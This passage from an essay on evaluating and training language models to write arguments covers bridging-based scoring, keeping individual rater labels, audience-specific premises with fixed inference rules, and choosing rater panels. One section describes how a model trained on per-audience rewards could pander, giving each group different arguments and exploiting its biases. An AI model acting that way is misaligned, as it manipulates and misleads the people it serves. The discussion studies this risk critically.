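Other rules reward arguments that people approve of despite usually disagreeing with one another. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, uses this approach to decide which notes to display. A simple version for arguments would estimate each rater's position on a dividing line from their past ratings, then fit the following equation:

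predicted score = broad appeal + (rater's position × argument's slant)

If members of the 70% group have a position of +1 and everyone else has −1, P has a broad appeal of 0.55 and a slant of 0.35, so it scores 0.90 with that group and 0.20 with everyone else. Q has a broad appeal of 0.60 and no slant, so it ranks first by broad appeal. But this rule doesn't always favour the safer argument. An argument that scored 1.0 with one group and 0.3 with the other would have a broad appeal of 0.65 and rank above Q.

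Approval from both sides is better evidence of quality than an ordinary average when people's bias follows the dividing line. Dutch students tended to judge an attack on their own view more harshly, so when people on both sides rate an argument highly, bias in favour of its conclusion is a less likely explanation. An arguer who has to satisfy opponents also can't dismiss them as unreasonable. One of the main objections to Perelman's universal audience was that it let arguers do this.

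But the rule still measures the approval of actual people, who may share a mistake, whereas Perelman's universal audience represents what reasonable people ought to accept. For example, liberals and conservatives who all attended the same kind of school could both admire a bad statistical argument. The rule also corrects only for divisions that are detectable in the ratings, and a small minority may have given too few ratings for its disagreement to show.

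Rewarding broad appeal could also favor arguments that are merely inoffensive. Q might score 0.6 with everyone because it is fairly sound or because it says almost nothing, and the scores alone can't show which. Researchers could test this by taking sound arguments on divisive topics, adding a flaw to half of them, and including some vague arguments that nobody would dislike. If broad appeal separated the sound arguments from the flawed and vague ones better than a plain average did, the rule would be tracking something closer to acceptability. If the vague arguments scored highest, the rule would mainly be rewarding inoffensiveness.

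### Minority judgments, errors and pandering

Supporters of perspectivism, the practice of keeping individual judgments instead of merging them, argue that merging can discard the views of people who are right or at least reasonable. Romberg and colleagues point out that a majority vote can exclude an underrepresented group entirely. They add that a minority view may later become the majority view, so models that preserve minority judgments should handle social change better. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers who merge labels are choosing whose judgments count without saying so. On average, 74% of the raters in their toxicity dataset were White, though no one had decided that White raters should have that much influence.

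Critics can object that some disagreement between raters is error. A rater who misses the word "don't" in a sentence about gun control has misread it, and a model shouldn't preserve that misreading as a perspective. Heinisch and colleagues assume that their raters' differences are legitimate but admit that some may come from unreliable labelling or unclear guidelines.

This objection applies to treating every label as correct, which keeping the labels separate does not require. Once labels have been merged, nobody can tell whether a dissenting rater misread the text or saw a flaw that the others missed. Romberg and colleagues note that releasing individual labels also helps researchers who want a single true answer, because it lets them look for errors. Both sides therefore have reason to keep individual labels, and their disagreement is over whether a model should learn to reproduce them.

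A more serious objection is that a model fitted to each audience learns to please it. In the Dutch dialogue about class sizes, students who disagreed with the politician tended to find the personal attack reasonable, and the others tended not to. A reward model fitted to the politician's opponents would score such attacks as good arguments, and a language model trained on those scores would write more of them for those readers. It could write the reverse for the politician's supporters, and neither group would see what the other was being told.

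Perspectivists can correctly reply that a pooled model panders too, but to the majority. However, a pooled model gives everyone the same argument, so people who dislike it can object publicly. A model that adapts to each reader removes that check, and it can exploit each group's particular biases instead of only those that most people share.

A better reply is that a prediction of how people will react can be used as feedback instead of as a reward. A writer who learns that shopkeepers will probably reject an argument for closing a street can find out why and answer their objection. This is close to Govier's advice to imagine distant readers. The same prediction becomes dangerous when a developer trains a language model to maximise it, because flattering the shopkeepers may be easier than answering them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, methods that made models more persuasive also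 made them less accurate. This reply therefore supports using models of audiences to give feedback, but does little to justify using them as rewards.

### Varying premises and values but not inference

One compromise would be to let premises and values vary with the audience but keep the rules of inference fixed. Bench-Capon's model and the Bayesian account both have this structure.

This would replace the single reward in training with two judgments. The first would test, by the same standard for every audience, whether an argument's reasons support its conclusion. The second would use a model of the audience to rank the arguments that passed, favouring those whose premises the audience accepts and whose values it ranks highly. Residents who care most about safety might read that closing the street would protect children, and those who care most about livelihoods might read that it would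 bring the shops more customers, if there were evidence for that. The personal attack on the politician would fail the first test, even if the politician's opponents liked it.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) measures something like these two judgments separately. It ranks 22 debaters once by an automatic verdict based on formal argumentation theory and once by how persuasive crowd workers found them. The crowd workers agreed little with one another (an alpha of 0.188), so a reward based on persuasiveness alone would depend heavily on who was asked.

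There is also modest evidence that people agree more when they judge only the inference. In Heinisch and colleagues' data, raters were unanimous on about two-thirds of the arguments when judging validity (whether the premise justifies the conclusion), and on about half when judging novelty. Three raters answering by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time, and chance agreement would be higher if one answer was much more common. But at least one careful rater dissented about validity on about a third of the arguments, so the fixed check would need a standard that raters don't all currently share.

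If the compromise lets premises vary freely, a model could give astrologers well-reasoned arguments based on their horoscopes. Ranking truth above every other value, as Bench-Capon suggests, would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide which premises are true. A more moderate version would let premises vary only when people have different evidence or when the evidence is unclear.

Premises are also hard to separate from rules of inference, as with the rater who trusted the village elder. The developer has to decide whether that trust is a premise, which can vary by audience, or a rule, which must be the same for everyone. The compromise is still the best of these proposals for training a model to write arguments, because it rules out the most obvious kinds of pandering and requires the developer to state which standards are fixed. But it won't satisfy anyone who thinks rules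 of inference legitimately differ between audiences.

### Choosing the audience

Developers often don't state who the audience is. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, and only 29 both pursued one of the aims the reviewers describe and measured it against a specified group of real people. Some of the others had different goals, such as adapting to a single user.

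In jury learning, whoever runs the system picks the jurors. Of the sixteen moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study, thirteen said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Seven cited a group's relevant experience as a reason to give it more or less voice. These are good reasons for judging whether a comment is toxic, because the people it targets know most about the harm it does.

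They apply less well to arguments. Someone whose job depends on a factory may know more about whether an argument's premises are true, but having a stake in the conclusion doesn't make that person better at judging whether it follows. The class-size and religion experiments suggest that a stake can make people worse at judging this. A fair panel might therefore give affected people more say over premises and values, and include people from both sides of the issue when it judges the inference.

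The right audience also depends on what the tool is for. A writing assistant for a union organiser can reasonably model the union's members, since the organiser has to convince them. A tool that ranks arguments for a public consultation should represent everyone the decision will bind, including those likely to lose out. A user who wants to know whether an argument is any good should probably not be the only one choosing the audience, because it would be easy to pick people who already agree.

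Gordon and colleagues recognise that a developer could leave out a relevant group, choose racist jurors, or blame the jury for an unpopular decision. They argue that the organisation stays responsible, and that it should publish the make-up of its juries and let outsiders see how other juries would decide. In American courts, both sides can object to the choice of jurors, and a similar process could work for these juries. Publication would put raters at risk, since details such as religion or sexual orientation could identify them if the data leaked.

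Companies that make general-purpose chatbots have the hardest time choosing an audience, because their users include people on every side of almost every issue. Pooling all their labels doesn't avoid the choice, since the raters who happened to take the job are also a particular audience.
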